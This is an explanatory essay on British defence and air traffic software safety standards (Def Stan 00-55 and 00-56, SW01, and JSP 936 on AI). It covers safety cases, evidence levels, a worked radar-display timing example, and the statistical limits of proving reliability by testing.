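A goal-based standard probably would not have rescued the purchase, because an engineer who cannot see the code has little evidence to put in a proof and not much more to put in a safety case. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues introduced a standard of best practice that the ministry had commissioned to help people apply the goal-based 00-56. They cited the Chinook Mk 3 as a project that had suffered from the lack of clear guidance, because the ministry's team had struggled to determine whether the helicopter's cockpit display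 and engine control software was safe.

Keeping the aircraft on the ground also carried risks. The committee found that British troops in Afghanistan had to manage with fewer helicopters and make more dangerous journeys by road. For special operations in low light, the ministry fitted its older Chinooks with a night-vision package that made them harder to fly. The ministry had to consider these risks when it decided how much evidence to demand, although they don't excuse flying on unexamined software.

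Some of the delay and expense had little to do with software. The auditors concluded that the ministry would not have needed the conversion if it had moved faster on Fix to Field. The committee added that the ministry had assessed the conversion without consulting Boeing about costs or timing, and that the estimate then rose by 70 per cent.

### The American reform

The US military had started moving in the same direction about ten years earlier. Terry Jaggers, the Air Force's standardization executive, wrote in the *Defense Standardization Program Journal* (2005) that from the mid-1990s the military's standardization programme had shifted from detailed military specifications to performance requirements and made more use of industry standards. He said that detailed standards stopped developers from "reinventing the wheel" but could slow the arrival of new technology, and that the reform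 made it easier to introduce.

Jaggers then conceded that the reform "may have gone further than needed". The Air Force now wanted a more balanced approach, choosing the right standard for each job, whether detailed or performance-based, military or civil. These remarks appeared in the July to September issue, a few months after the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete.

The parallel is limited because Jaggers named no project that had suffered and was writing about everything an air force buys. The same issue has articles on engine lubricants and on the connections between aircraft and their weapons. Jaggers saw mostly lower costs and equipment that works together as the benefits of standards, and the column doesn't discuss proof or safety-critical software. It does show that a very large buyer had found reasons to keep some of its detailed specifications. Becht's criticism of the British reform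 is more relevant. Becht thought that 00-56 might, by 2007, have gone too far in trying to be completely flexible, and that it needed to prescribe some structure and a minimum of process.

### If proof had worked perfectly

If proof had worked as well as its keenest supporters hoped, on every kind of program and at a reasonable price, the ministry could have answered its critics with results, and the disagreement between standards would have been no reason to withdraw 00-55. Much of the argument from cost would also have disappeared. The argument from ageing would have been reduced to a worry that something better might come along, which the ministry could have addressed by accepting any method that a supplier showed to be at least as strong.

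The argument about bought-in software would have held however good the required methods were, because nobody can use a method of writing software on code that already exists. But that doesn't explain why the ministry also dropped its requirement for suppliers writing new software. It could have kept 00-55 for new code and asked for a different kind of evidence about bought-in components.

The argument from responsibility also still holds, since a firm can follow an excellent method without thinking much about the aircraft. But Issue 2 already required a software safety case alongside the prescribed methods, so the ministry did not need to drop the rules to make suppliers argue that their software was safe.

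The ministry's manual lists some advantages of prescription that would also apply. People can follow a prescriptive rule without deep expertise, it is easier to put into a contract, and budget or schedule pressure is less likely to compromise it. In the Chinook contract, for example, a clause requiring the supplier to hand over the code for analysis would have been short and easy to check, and it would have forced open discussion of the argument about similarity while the ministry could still withdraw.

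There is also some evidence that a successful method can fall out of use when nobody requires it. Jones and Thomas describe how IBM's Hursley laboratory worked with Oxford University to specify parts of CICS in Z, the notation later used on SHOLIS. CICS was a transaction system for banks and shops, with well over half a million lines of code. Oxford and IBM reported that the engineers found more problems early and had significantly fewer overall, and their collaboration won a Queen's Award in 1992. When four of the people involved met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at Hursley.

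Jones, who consulted on the project and is not a neutral witness, says this happened because there were not quite enough supporters inside the company, some of them moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers chose the methods for later releases. One fairly senior manager, when told that Z was only mathematical notation, replied, "I hate mathematics". IBM was free to drop a method supported by its own figures, and after April 2005 a defence supplier had much the same freedom, as long as it could persuade the ministry that its other evidence was good enough.

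## How does a goal-based standard work in practice?

After 2005, contractors no longer had to follow a list of software techniques, but Def Stan 00-56 still required a lot of work from them. Issue 3 was interim, and Issue 4 replaced it on 1 June 2007 with changes that the Ministry of Defence described as clarifications. The mandatory part is 18 pages long, and the Ministry issued 82 pages of optional guidance with it.

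### From hazards to a safety case

The contractor first has to identify every credible hazard, meaning a state of the system that could lead to an accident. It enters each one in a hazard log, which it keeps up to date throughout the contract. It then works out how each hazard could lead to an accident, how bad the accident would be and how likely it is, and records its assumptions so that somebody else can reconstruct the estimates. Finally, the contractor and the ministry agree on criteria that divide risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable.

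If a risk is too high, the contractor must try to reduce it in a set order. Suppose the gun turret of an armoured vehicle could swing round and hit a soldier climbing out of a hatch. The first choice is to eliminate the hazard, such as by moving the hatch out of the gun's path. If that isn't possible, the contractor can add an engineered safeguard, such as a switch that cuts power to the turret while the hatch is open. The last choice is to train the crew to shout a warning. The contractor normally continues until the risk is ALARP and at least tolerable. The ministry also weighs lost military capability against the reduction in risk, so it could decide against a switch that stopped the crew from aiming the gun whenever the hatch was open.

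The contractor then has to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" safety case. The evidence must be objective where possible, and its amount and quality must match the risk the system would pose without any safeguards, the system's complexity, and how unfamiliar the circumstances are. Evidence for a safeguard must match the risk that the safeguard is supposed to remove. If the switch were the soldier's main protection, the contractor would need strong evidence that it worked.

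In its guidance, the Ministry of Defence adds that an unfamiliar solution to a familiar problem, such as automating a manual task, needs its own justification. If the problem is unfamiliar too, the contractor needs much more detailed analysis and deeper evidence.

The standard still prescribes a good deal. On every project, the contractor must keep a hazard log, write a safety management plan, set up a safety committee and appoint a project safety manager. It must also analyse data from the system in use, and act if the data refute the safety case. The standard leaves open how to write and check the software.

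Issue 4 also lets the ministry decide whether to have an independent safety auditor, which the 1991 version of 00-55 had required for the most critical software. The contractor must still audit its own work, using people from outside the team concerned. Making the independent auditor optional seems like a mistake, because a safety argument needs a sceptical outside reader even more than a checklist does.

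### Ranking the evidence

Issue 4 requires diverse evidence, so that a mistake in one item does not bring down the whole argument. For a ranking, contractors can turn to the Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guide to drawing safety arguments as diagrams. It lists four kinds of argument in general order of merit:

1. deterministic, such as a formal proof or a measurement that others can repeat;
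2. probabilistic, such as a statistical estimate of reliability with a stated level of confidence;
3. review, preferably with figures showing that the review process works;
4. qualitative or indirect, such as the process that the developers followed or the competence of the staff.

The ministry had stopped requiring proof, but it still ranks proof in the top group of evidence. The weakest argument a contractor can make is that it followed a good process. This ranking is only general. In the earlier wind alarm example, a proof based on a mistaken specification would be less useful than a conversation with a navy pilot.

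A ranking also doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. The conference paper *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* (2009) calls this one of the most subtle questions in building a safety argument. Menon and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for missing information that weakens confidence in a claim. They consider such gaps almost inevitable, and would accept one if the cost of closing it were out of proportion to the benefit. This applies the reasoning behind ALARP to evidence, where it is harder to use because the benefit of closing a gap may be unknown. For example, developers who don't know how the software behaves when two sensors disagree can't say how much it would be worth to find out.

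Menon and colleagues also want assessors to check that the contractor has searched for evidence against its own case. This check matters because the contractor chooses the argument, collects the evidence, and wants the ministry to accept both.

### SW01, the rules for air traffic software

The Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, wrote SW01 for the software in ground systems that air traffic controllers rely on. Penny and colleagues described a draft in 2001 that asked for arguments and evidence on four assurance objectives:

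- Requirements validity: the software's safety requirements state what is necessary and sufficient for safety.
- Requirements satisfaction: the software meets those requirements.
- Requirements traceability: an assessor can follow each requirement through the design into the program, and the program's other functions do not harm safety.
- Configuration consistency: all the evidence relates to a known version of the program.

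The Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2003) added a fifth objective, freedom from interference by other functions. Its main goal no longer required risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), only tolerable. Only the objectives in SW01 are mandatory. The rest is guidance, and an air traffic service provider can propose another way to show that it meets the objectives.

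Under SW01, each claim needs both direct and backing evidence. Direct evidence, such as a test result, bears on the claim itself. Backing evidence gives the regulator reason to trust the direct evidence, for instance by showing that the test equipment worked. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Air Traffic Services Safety Requirements* (2019) gives the example of a provider claiming that its test results apply to a particular version of the program. The version numbers on the test records are direct evidence, and an audit of the numbering is backing evidence.

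The amount of evidence depends on the assurance evidence level (AEL), which runs from 1 to 5. An AEL sets out what the regulator needs to see before it can approve the system, whereas a SIL points the developer to suitable practices. The provider assigns an AEL to each safety requirement. For a requirement about timing, the 2003 guidance works roughly like this:

| AEL | Worst consequence if the software fails to meet the requirement | Minimum evidence about timing | Who assesses the evidence |
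|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No immediate effect on safety | Testing | The provider or its supplier, which can simply state that the tests followed good practice |
| 2 | Slight reduction in safety margins | Testing | The same, but with documented criteria and results |
| 3 | Major reduction | Analysis, supported by testing | The same, with reports checking the criteria and results |
| 4 | Large reduction | Rigorous analysis, supported by testing | An independent department |
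| 5 | Complete loss of safety margins | Proof, supported by testing | An independent organisation |

At the higher levels, particularly above 3, the authority considers a single argument insufficient, so the provider adds a second, independent argument by using a different kind of evidence or having another team repeat the work. The second argument doesn't have to establish the whole claim, but it must not contradict the first.

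Penny and colleagues wanted the level to depend on more than the consequences of failure. They thought that a project under stress, with inexperienced contractors, a long chain of contracts and a complex requirement, needed more scrutiny than a small repeat job by one experienced contractor. They tried scoring methods and decision graphs, but could not find a procedure suitable for a published regulation.

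The 2003 edition includes tables for setting the level. The provider starts with the worst consequence and subtracts up to four levels for safeguards elsewhere in the system. But the tables don't account for a novel design or a project in trouble, so the authority solved only the easier part of the problem.

The provider sets the levels, and the regulator reviews them when the system comes up for approval. The authority's reason is that requirements change throughout development, so it would be extremely impractical for a regulator to agree every change. Setting its own levels gives the provider an incentive to choose low ones, which require less evidence. If the regulator disagrees, the provider may find out only after it has finished the software.

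### A worked example: the two-second display

This example uses invented timings and test results, but its requirement is adapted from a sample for a radar data processor in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance for Producing SW 01 Safety Arguments for COTS Equipment* (2010). The display must show each new aircraft position within two seconds, and may miss that limit at most once in 250 hours (4 × 10⁻³ times an hour). The authority wants this precision because vague faults, such as "corruption" of radar data, are hard to test for.

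An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers about 500 metres in two seconds. If the display falls much further behind than that, the controller could let two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. In the 2003 tables, this loss of separation belongs to level 3. The provider has a monitor that warns the controller when the picture is out of date, so it could argue for level 2, where tests alone may be enough. But the monitor runs on the same computer as the display, and both would stop if the computer froze. The provider therefore stays at level 3 and prepares a main argument from analysis and a second one from testing:

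- Claim: the display takes more than two seconds to show a new position no more than once in 250 hours.
  - Main argument: no path through the program takes as long as two seconds.
    - Direct evidence: an analysis of the code finds a worst case of 1.6 seconds with 300 aircraft on the screen.
    - Backing evidence: checks on the analysis tool and the analysts' qualifications, and a measurement confirming the processor speed they assumed.
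  - Second argument: the display kept up in realistic tests.
    - Direct evidence: testers ran it for 750 hours, with up to 300 aircraft, and saw no late update.
    - Backing evidence: traffic records supporting the choice of 300 aircraft, and version numbers showing that the testers used the program now up for approval.

In a full diagram, claims, arguments and evidence appear in boxes of different shapes. Evidence connects to a claim only through an argument, because somebody has to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

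The test runs for 750 hours, about a month, because a run of that length without a late update gives 95 per cent confidence that late updates happen no more than once in 250 hours on average. That is the confidence level set in the authority's guidance for such tests. If late updates happened at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in 750 hours would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent.

An assessor could begin by asking who decided that two seconds was safe, and at what point the measurement starts. If it starts when the display receives the data, and the data took three seconds to cross the network, the controller may be looking at a position almost five seconds old. The provider's evidence would all correctly show that the system met a requirement that was itself wrong.

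The assessor should also notice that both arguments depend on the figure of 300 aircraft. If storms divert traffic and the display has to handle 400, the analysis and the tests both stop applying. The second argument is therefore less independent than it looks, and the provider needs to show either that 400 aircraft is impossible or what the display does with that many.

Other software on the same computer can also cause delays. For example, a recording function might copy the day's data to disc every midnight and occupy the processor for several seconds. The analysts may have left it out because it has nothing to do with safety, and the testers would miss the delay too if they had switched recording off.

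The argument could also fail if controllers at another airport with the same display had logged a four-second freeze. Under the 2003 guidance, the provider should identify any evidence that contradicts its claim. If it cannot resolve the contradiction, it should not treat the requirement as satisfied, however good the analysis is. If the provider patched the software after the tests, even slightly, it would have to show why the old results still applied to the new version.

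The tree omits both the midnight recording and the network delay. In its guide to diagrams, the Ministry of Defence warns that they can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour" if people use them badly, and that omissions are harder to spot than mistakes in what the diagram includes. A tidy tree helps an assessor follow the provider's reasoning, but the assessor also needs to know enough about air traffic control to see what is missing.

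Def Stan 00-55 also required suppliers of the most critical software to analyse how long their programs took to run, so a supplier might do much the same timing analysis under either kind of rule. But under SW01 the supplier also has to explain what the result means for a controller, and if the display were less critical, the supplier could rely on testing alone. A goal-based standard works only if the regulator has someone who would think to ask about the midnight recording.

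### The difficulties that its designers foresaw

By 2001, some contractors were already struggling with the parts of 00-55 and 00-56 that required safety arguments. Penny and colleagues gave several reasons. Safety expertise was scarce, and outside specialists might not know the industry or how the product was made. Many firms also left safety until the end and expected their safety staff to justify a finished design. In the display example, a safety engineer who joined early could have put the monitor on a separate computer, but one who joined after the design was complete could only have explained why the monitor did not count.

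Sometimes the evidence did not exist. A bought-in component might come with little information about its quality, or the tests might not address the safety goals. A supplier might have kept a list of faults without recording how long the equipment had been running. Such a list cannot support a claim about reliability, because the failure rate cannot be calculated without the running time.

Penny and colleagues expected the change to take several years and recommended training, software tools and shared examples of good safety cases. They admitted that real examples might be hard to find because companies keep them confidential.

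The Civil Aviation Authority published SW01 in December 2002 but did not issue guidance on off-the-shelf equipment until September 2008, nearly six years later. In the 2010 edition, it reported that everyone agreed with the principles of SW01, but that providers were unclear how to meet its objectives.

The 2010 guidance therefore supplies template arguments for standard products such as modems and network switches. The provider copies the text, adapts it slightly and inserts references to its own evidence. It must then collect 100 points from a table of evidence about how often the equipment fails, and another 100 from a table about whether it does what it should. A provider that uses the guidance can use only the kinds of evidence in those tables.

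Penny and colleagues had hoped to replace a "tick-box mentality" with argument, and a points table is close to a list of boxes to tick. It is still reasonable for a modem, which hardly needs an original argument for each installation. The authority limited the scheme to equipment with modest reliability requirements, recommended that providers do more than it required, and let them use another method. It also kept the provider responsible for checking that each template argument was valid for its equipment. But a busy provider is likely to stop once it reaches 100 points.

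### A reason to hold back good evidence

A firm may also have strong evidence but prefer not to show it. The objection to formal proofs at NATS, which Jones and Thomas reported, shows why.

Under a goal-based rule, the regulator has to judge what evidence it can reasonably expect, based partly on what firms have already given it. A firm that volunteers a proof may win approval for one system more easily but then face a higher standard on the next, so it has a reason to submit only enough evidence to pass. If every firm does this, the regulator may still think a technique is impractical after several firms have used it successfully.

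A rule that requires proof removes this incentive, because every supplier of equally critical software has to provide it. It also gives suppliers little reason to offer more than the rule requires. The tables in SW01 partly address this by listing what is normally enough at level 3, so a provider has less reason to fear that a proof it offers now will later become compulsory.

There is little evidence that firms behave this way. Jones and Thomas report a single remark from one meeting, and Thomas had founded a company that sold this kind of work. The objection also did not stop NATS from using formal methods. NATS gave the contract for the new control system, iFACTS, to Altran UK (formerly Praxis), which delivered it using Z and SPARK.

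## Why was Def Stan 00-55 brought back in 2014?

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) declared Def Stan 00-55 obsolete in 2005. People expected Def Stan 00-56 to provide guidance on software, but despite several attempts, that guidance "proved elusive", as Jolliffe put it. Meanwhile, 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry also needed clarity and consistency when it bought software, so it decided to issue 00-55 again.

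The downloads are weak evidence of what suppliers wanted. Some readers probably wanted a model of good practice, but others may have needed only the definitions of the integrity levels, or may have been maintaining equipment built under the old text. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's procurement arm, confirmed that existing projects could keep using the issues of the standards named in their contracts.

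The need for consistency is a stronger reason. Under 00-56, each contractor proposed its own evidence and each ministry team judged it. Two teams buying similar radios could have asked for very different amounts of work, and a supplier bidding to both would have struggled to price either job.

The ALARP test also works better when there is a software standard to point to. In the 2023 issue of 00-56, the Ministry of Defence cites official guidance that contractors can show a low risk is ALARP by following up-to-date standards and established good practice. For a higher but tolerable risk, they have to consider further measures as well. In both cases, the ministry and the contractor need to know what good practice is, and for almost ten years the ministry had no current standard of its own that defined it for software.

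### The Standard of Best Practice

The ministry tried to fill the gap by commissioning a Standard of Best Practice from a group at the University of York. Menon and colleagues completed the first issue in August 2009, more than four years after the withdrawal. Its topics included bought-in software and the use of civil standards on military projects.

Def Stan 00-56 required contractors to produce a convincing safety case. The Standard of Best Practice added a series of decisions for managers to make during the project. For each one, it listed the information they needed, what to compare it with (such as safety arguments from similar projects), and the criteria for judging it. Managers could then let the project continue, continue with extra safety work, repeat a step or stop.

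Suppose a supplier builds a cockpit display around a graphics library, and the library's owner refuses to release the code. The supplier would disclose this gap in one of its regular safety reports. If it had a credible plan, such as extra tests of everything the library draws, the managers could let the work continue on condition that the supplier followed the plan. Otherwise, the project would enter a "containment" phase, in which the managers would decide whether any proposed remedy was good enough. The project could not move on to acceptance until they judged the safety argument acceptable.

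The guidance also covered the choice of supplier, the stage at which the ministry had failed to secure access to the Chinook Mk 3's code. Def Stan 00-56 could not cover this stage because it applied only once there was a contract.

But the Standard of Best Practice gave programmers no explicit advice, because Menon and colleagues thought it would conflict with the goal-based approach of 00-56. A supplier could learn that its safety case had to show that the software was free of basic errors, such as division by zero, but not which methods would be enough to show it. The Standard therefore lacked much of what a reader of the old 00-55 would have been looking for.

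The York group was still working on the problem when Hawkins and Kelly (2012) set out, in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, what information a software supplier should provide to support the safety case for a whole aircraft, ship or vehicle. They wanted to spare suppliers "ambiguity, inconsistency and uncertainty", which is close to Jolliffe's explanation of why the ministry revived 00-55.

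### What the new standard requires

The MOD published a draft in July 2014. *New draft of 00-55 now available* (Parsons, 2014) advertised a London seminar on it called "The return of the MOD software standard?" The MOD published the interim version, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2014), on 12 December. It replaced this version in April 2016 and again in July 2021.

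The title no longer mentions software because the standard covers "programmable elements", which can be either software or complex electronics, such as chips whose logic engineers configure after manufacture.

The new standard did not restore the general requirement for formal methods. Instead, the contractor normally adopts an open standard (a published civil or international one) and agrees the choice with the ministry. In the guidance, DE&S lists IEC 61508, DO-178 for aircraft software and DO-254 for aircraft electronics as examples. IEC 61508 only recommends formal methods, even for SIL 4 software.

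The contractor also has to meet five objectives, which DE&S sets out in more technical language:

1. Define safety requirements that deal with the element's part in each hazard.
2. Preserve those requirements as engineers break them down into more detailed ones.
3. Show that the element meets them.
4. Find and deal with failures that arise from unintended behaviour.
5. Justify as much confidence in all this as the element's share of the risk demands.

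The objectives closely follow principles that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, drew from existing standards and best practice. They considered these principles the same in every industry, whatever the details of its standards.

Suppose a contractor supplies a navigation display for a military transport aircraft. The contractor first works out what could happen if the display showed the wrong position. That determines how much "design integrity" the display needs, meaning how far the crew must be able to trust its design. The contractor then proposes to follow DO-178, and the ministry agrees.

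But DO-178 was written for civil aircraft, and an enemy may jam or fake the satellite signals that the display relies on. The ministry calls the extra demands of military use the "Military Delta". To meet them, the contractor might add tests with false signals, or make the display warn the crew when the position from the satellites doesn't match the aircraft's other instruments.

The result combines both kinds of rule:

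| Part of the new 00-55 | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Five objectives | The results to achieve | The methods |
| Failure assessment | The contractor must analyse how the element could contribute to hazards | How to carry out the analysis |
| Open standard | The contractor must select one and agree it with the ministry, or justify an alternative | Which standard; once agreed, it may prescribe a great deal |
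| Military Delta | The contractor must make up for what the open standard lacks | How to do so |

This addresses one of the main objections to the old 00-55. A display that an American firm developed for airliners under DO-178 could come with much of its evidence already complete, so the contractor could concentrate on the military additions. The ministry also lets civil committees update the detailed methods, in line with its policy of using military standards only where necessary.

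The contractor also learns what evidence the ministry expects when they agree on the standard, whereas a provider working under SW01 might learn this too late.

### More prescription by default

In 2014, the standard required the contractor to propose and justify its use of recognised good practice. The MOD's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021) instead makes good practice the primary way to comply and requires the contractor to justify any alternative.

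The contractor for the navigation display would now have to justify departing from DO-178, but not following it. The practical change may be small, because both versions named an open standard as the preferred route. Still, the later wording gives an ordinary supplier a clearer starting point and allows an unusual one to argue for a different approach.

The 2021 issue is also meant to cover every current and emerging technology, though the MOD concedes that it is unlikely ever to do so fully. If the standard does not cover a technology, the contractor must propose a way to make up the shortfall in design integrity, and the project's safety committee must agree to it. The MOD and its contractors therefore negotiate new kinds of system case by case, much as they did under 00-56 alone.

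### Practice as desired, as required and as observed

A contractor can follow an open standard closely and still miss the five objectives. *Understanding safety engineering practice* (Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) examines this risk by distinguishing between the practice an organisation wants, the practice its rules require, and what its engineers actually do.

They used the principles behind 00-55 as the desired practice and turned the first one, on defining safety requirements, into seven criteria. For example, somebody must describe the software clearly, identify the hazards it could contribute to, and write requirements that others can verify. They then compared these criteria with ARP 4754A, a civil guideline for developing aircraft and their systems.

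ARP 4754A fully met only one of the seven, a description of the operating environment. In several places it refers to a document that none of its activities produce. For instance, it says engineers may use a description of the system when checking requirements, but does not say who should write that description or when. Osborne and colleagues also found no clear mapping from hazards to safety requirements.

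This doesn't show that aircraft developed under ARP 4754A are unsafe. The guideline relies on companion documents, including one on safety assessment, and leaves some details to each company. The researchers also wrote the seven criteria, and Hawkins had helped to write the principles behind them. Their more general criticism is stronger. The contractor must satisfy the clauses of 00-55, the chosen open standard, the Military Delta and the five objectives, but it isn't clear how satisfying the first three achieves the objectives.

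They also point out that the IEC 61508 committee chose the standard's techniques based on experience and judgement, not an evaluation of data. The ministry also relies on that judgement when it uses open standards.

The paper left the comparison with observed practice for later. Osborne's doctoral thesis, *Identifying Effective Improvements to Software Safety Practice* (2024), makes that comparison for one anonymous maker of military aircraft electronics, using interviews with a safety engineer and the leader of its software team.

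The safety engineer said that the firm divided its safety targets equally among ten systems. Osborne noted that this ignored how much each system contributed to a hazard. The firm's documents also recorded an analysis of software failures, but according to both engineers, the analysis did not cover how the software itself could fail. When the firm changed how it wrote safety requirements, it did not update its process documents, so an auditor who read only those documents would have misunderstood the process.

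The team leader said that when the firm reviewed its software safety requirements during an upgrade, it found that they were unfit for purpose and largely repeated other requirements. The firm's software design authority was happy to delete them, but a customer refused, so the engineers rewrote them. The team leader said the firm found nothing wrong with the existing software, and credited "great engineers doing the right thing", although nobody had recorded what they did. By this account, rewriting the requirements let the customer see how safe the product was without making it any safer.

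That is a real benefit, as the ministry's trouble with the Chinook Mk 3 shows. But it also means that asking for more documents may get a buyer better evidence without improving the product.

The team leader also said that colleagues disagreed about how to interpret DO-178C, the current version of the aircraft software standard, because none of them had been through a certification programme with it. The firm had given them no agreed interpretation. If other suppliers have the same difficulty, naming an open standard in a contract will not by itself give the ministry the consistency it wanted.

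Osborne draws no general conclusions from two interviews, and engineers may not work the way they say they do. The firm's older designs also still took their definitions of integrity levels from the 1997 issue of 00-55. The findings are therefore weak evidence of whether the new standard has improved software, although they do show one way people still used the old one.

### The rules in force in 2026

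The main rules for contractors are now Def Stan 00-056 Part 1 Issue 8, which the ministry published on 14 October 2023, and Def Stan 00-055 Issue 5, from 2021. The extra zeros are just a change of numbering. The regulator's code of practice for munitions and explosives, DSA's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), dates from February and still uses Issue 5 of 00-055. The code also has sections on agreeing an open standard, agreeing how much evidence to provide, and independent technical evaluation.

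The main change in Issue 8 of 00-056 was to replace every "should" in the requirements with "shall". The Ministry of Defence did this to avoid "commercial ambiguity", presumably because a contractor could read "should" as optional and leave the work out of its price. The ministry can still remove requirements that don't apply, but it must do so in a compliance matrix, either when it invites bids or in the contract. A contractor that uses a different safety standard must show that the requirements are equivalent and make up any shortfall.

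As with the 2021 change to 00-055, the contractor starts from a firm default and both sides record the exceptions. The requirements in 00-056 still mostly concern safety management and results, so the firmer wording does not turn it back into a list of programming techniques.

The ministry added a policy on AI for its own staff, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. The current text of Part 1, the MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), names 00-055 as the primary standard for software and requires projects to show compliance with 00-055 and 00-056 where appropriate. Under the policy, projects should use civil standards where possible and consult military ones for the Military Delta. Machine learning is the only AI technique that 00-055 covers, so a safety-related system that uses another technique, such as rules written by experts, may need additional measures.

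Machine learning makes one of the five objectives particularly difficult to meet. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement from the whole system down to the code that carries it out. But if a drone has to recognise ambulances, no line of its code defines what an ambulance looks like, because the system learned that from examples. JSP 936 therefore requires the project to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement.

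On the differences between assuring AI and assuring traditional software, the MOD considers it "neither possible nor appropriate to be prescriptive", because the technologies and ways of developing them vary so much. Even so, JSP 936 makes many activities compulsory. Projects must:

- analyse the hazards that the AI introduces, including faults in its data;
- keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification;
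- record where the data came from;
- show that the system behaves safely when it meets conditions it was not designed for;
- monitor its performance in use.

These rules prescribe activities but rarely specify how much of each is enough. For example, a project must monitor the AI "at an appropriate rate", which could mean every second for a drone and once a month for a system that orders spare parts. The policy does set one firm limit, which is that the ministry must not adopt an AI system if the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

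JSP 936 also allows a project to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. For instance, a route planner could be acceptable if its routes failed no more often than those of human planners. This is a sensible test if somebody has counted the human planners' failures under similar conditions, but otherwise it gives the safety case very little support.

The ministry's cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools and frameworks are still in development. *JSP 936*, a page from a toolkit on military AI ethics, lists the policy's second part, the guidance, as unavailable to the public. The Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon calls an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for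 it.

The ministry also needs people who can judge that evidence. When it published JSP 936, it had not set competency profiles for any AI-specific role. It told its organisations to work out what skills each role needed, and to bring in outside experts where their own staff lacked those skills.

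## Can software be shown to be safe by its results alone?

If a regulator could run the finished software for long enough and count the failures, it wouldn't need to choose between prescribed methods and safety arguments. This works well for some software, but for the most critical software the test would take far longer than anyone could wait.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose a program has a small chance *p* of failing on each input and receives *K* inputs an hour. The chance that it handles one input correctly is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). Because *p* is small, this is very close to e^(−*Kpt*). The product *Kp* is the failure rate per hour, usually written λ, so the chance of running for *t* hours without failing is about e^(−λ*t*).

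If the regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below λ, a program that fails at exactly that rate should have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving. Setting e^(−λ*t*) equal to 1 − confidence and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = −ln(1 − confidence) / λ

For 95 per cent confidence, the software must run without failing for about three times the average interval claimed between failures, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The radar display in the earlier example therefore needed 750 hours to support a claim of one late update in 250 hours.

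| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free running needed (95% confidence) | With one copy | With 100 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4 months | 30 hours |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years | 4 months |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,420 years | 34 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

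Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent lengthens the test only from 34 years to about 53, but claiming a failure rate ten times lower makes it ten times longer. Penny and colleagues put the limit for testing at 100,000 hours between failures, which is about the most a determined firm could test by running dozens of copies of the software for a year.

The last row matters because civil aviation uses that figure for catastrophic failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defended it as a reasonable goal. If a critical system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 airliners has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Service experience wouldn't confirm the figure either, because 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would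 take a thousand years to collect three billion hours.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that testers running one copy of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight should expect to wait 1.14 million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait is still 114 years. They added that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

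### What the formula assumes

These figures are optimistic, because the formula holds only under conditions that real tests often break.

Test inputs must resemble those in real use, in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to use a failure rate measured in one setting to calculate the rate in another. If flight software runs for a month without failure in simulated calm weather, that is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave in storms.

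The formula also treats each hour as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. This assumption can fail, as it did near Los Angeles in September 2004. Controllers there lost all voice contact with the aircraft they were directing because a countdown timer in their software had reached zero and shut the system down. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council study, records that aircraft came too close to each other at least five times. The aviation authority already knew of the bug and had ordered staff to restart the system every 30 days until it could distribute a patch, but nobody had followed the order. A tester who ran this software for a thousand separate weeks, restarting it each Monday, would have collected 19 years of failure-free running because the timer would never have come near zero.

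The software must also stay the same throughout the test. If a developer fixes a fault partway through, the earlier hours of testing were on a different program, and the fix may have introduced a worse fault. The National Research Council cites a study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, 242 of which were due to faulty software. Defects introduced during maintenance caused 192 of those 242. Developers who frequently retrain an AI model face the same difficulty when they test it.

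Finally, judging software by its results requires a way to detect failures. For a flight control system that produces ten outputs a second, this means having a trustworthy way to work out what each output should have been, for years.

Even a test with no failures supports only a limited claim about how long a program will keep running. Littlewood and Strigini found that when a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no earlier opinion about it should give it an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, such an observer should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a one in a thousand chance of lasting another million. An observer who gives it an even chance of a million hours after the same test must essentially have believed before the test began that it would last that long.

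### Ways to shorten the test

Some software can be tested in less time because it rarely has to act. A reactor's shutdown system may wait years between emergencies, so engineers state its reliability as the chance that it will fail when needed. They can then use the same reasoning to calculate how many trials they need, rather than how many hours. To support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that this chance is at most one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which would take about three weeks at a minute each.

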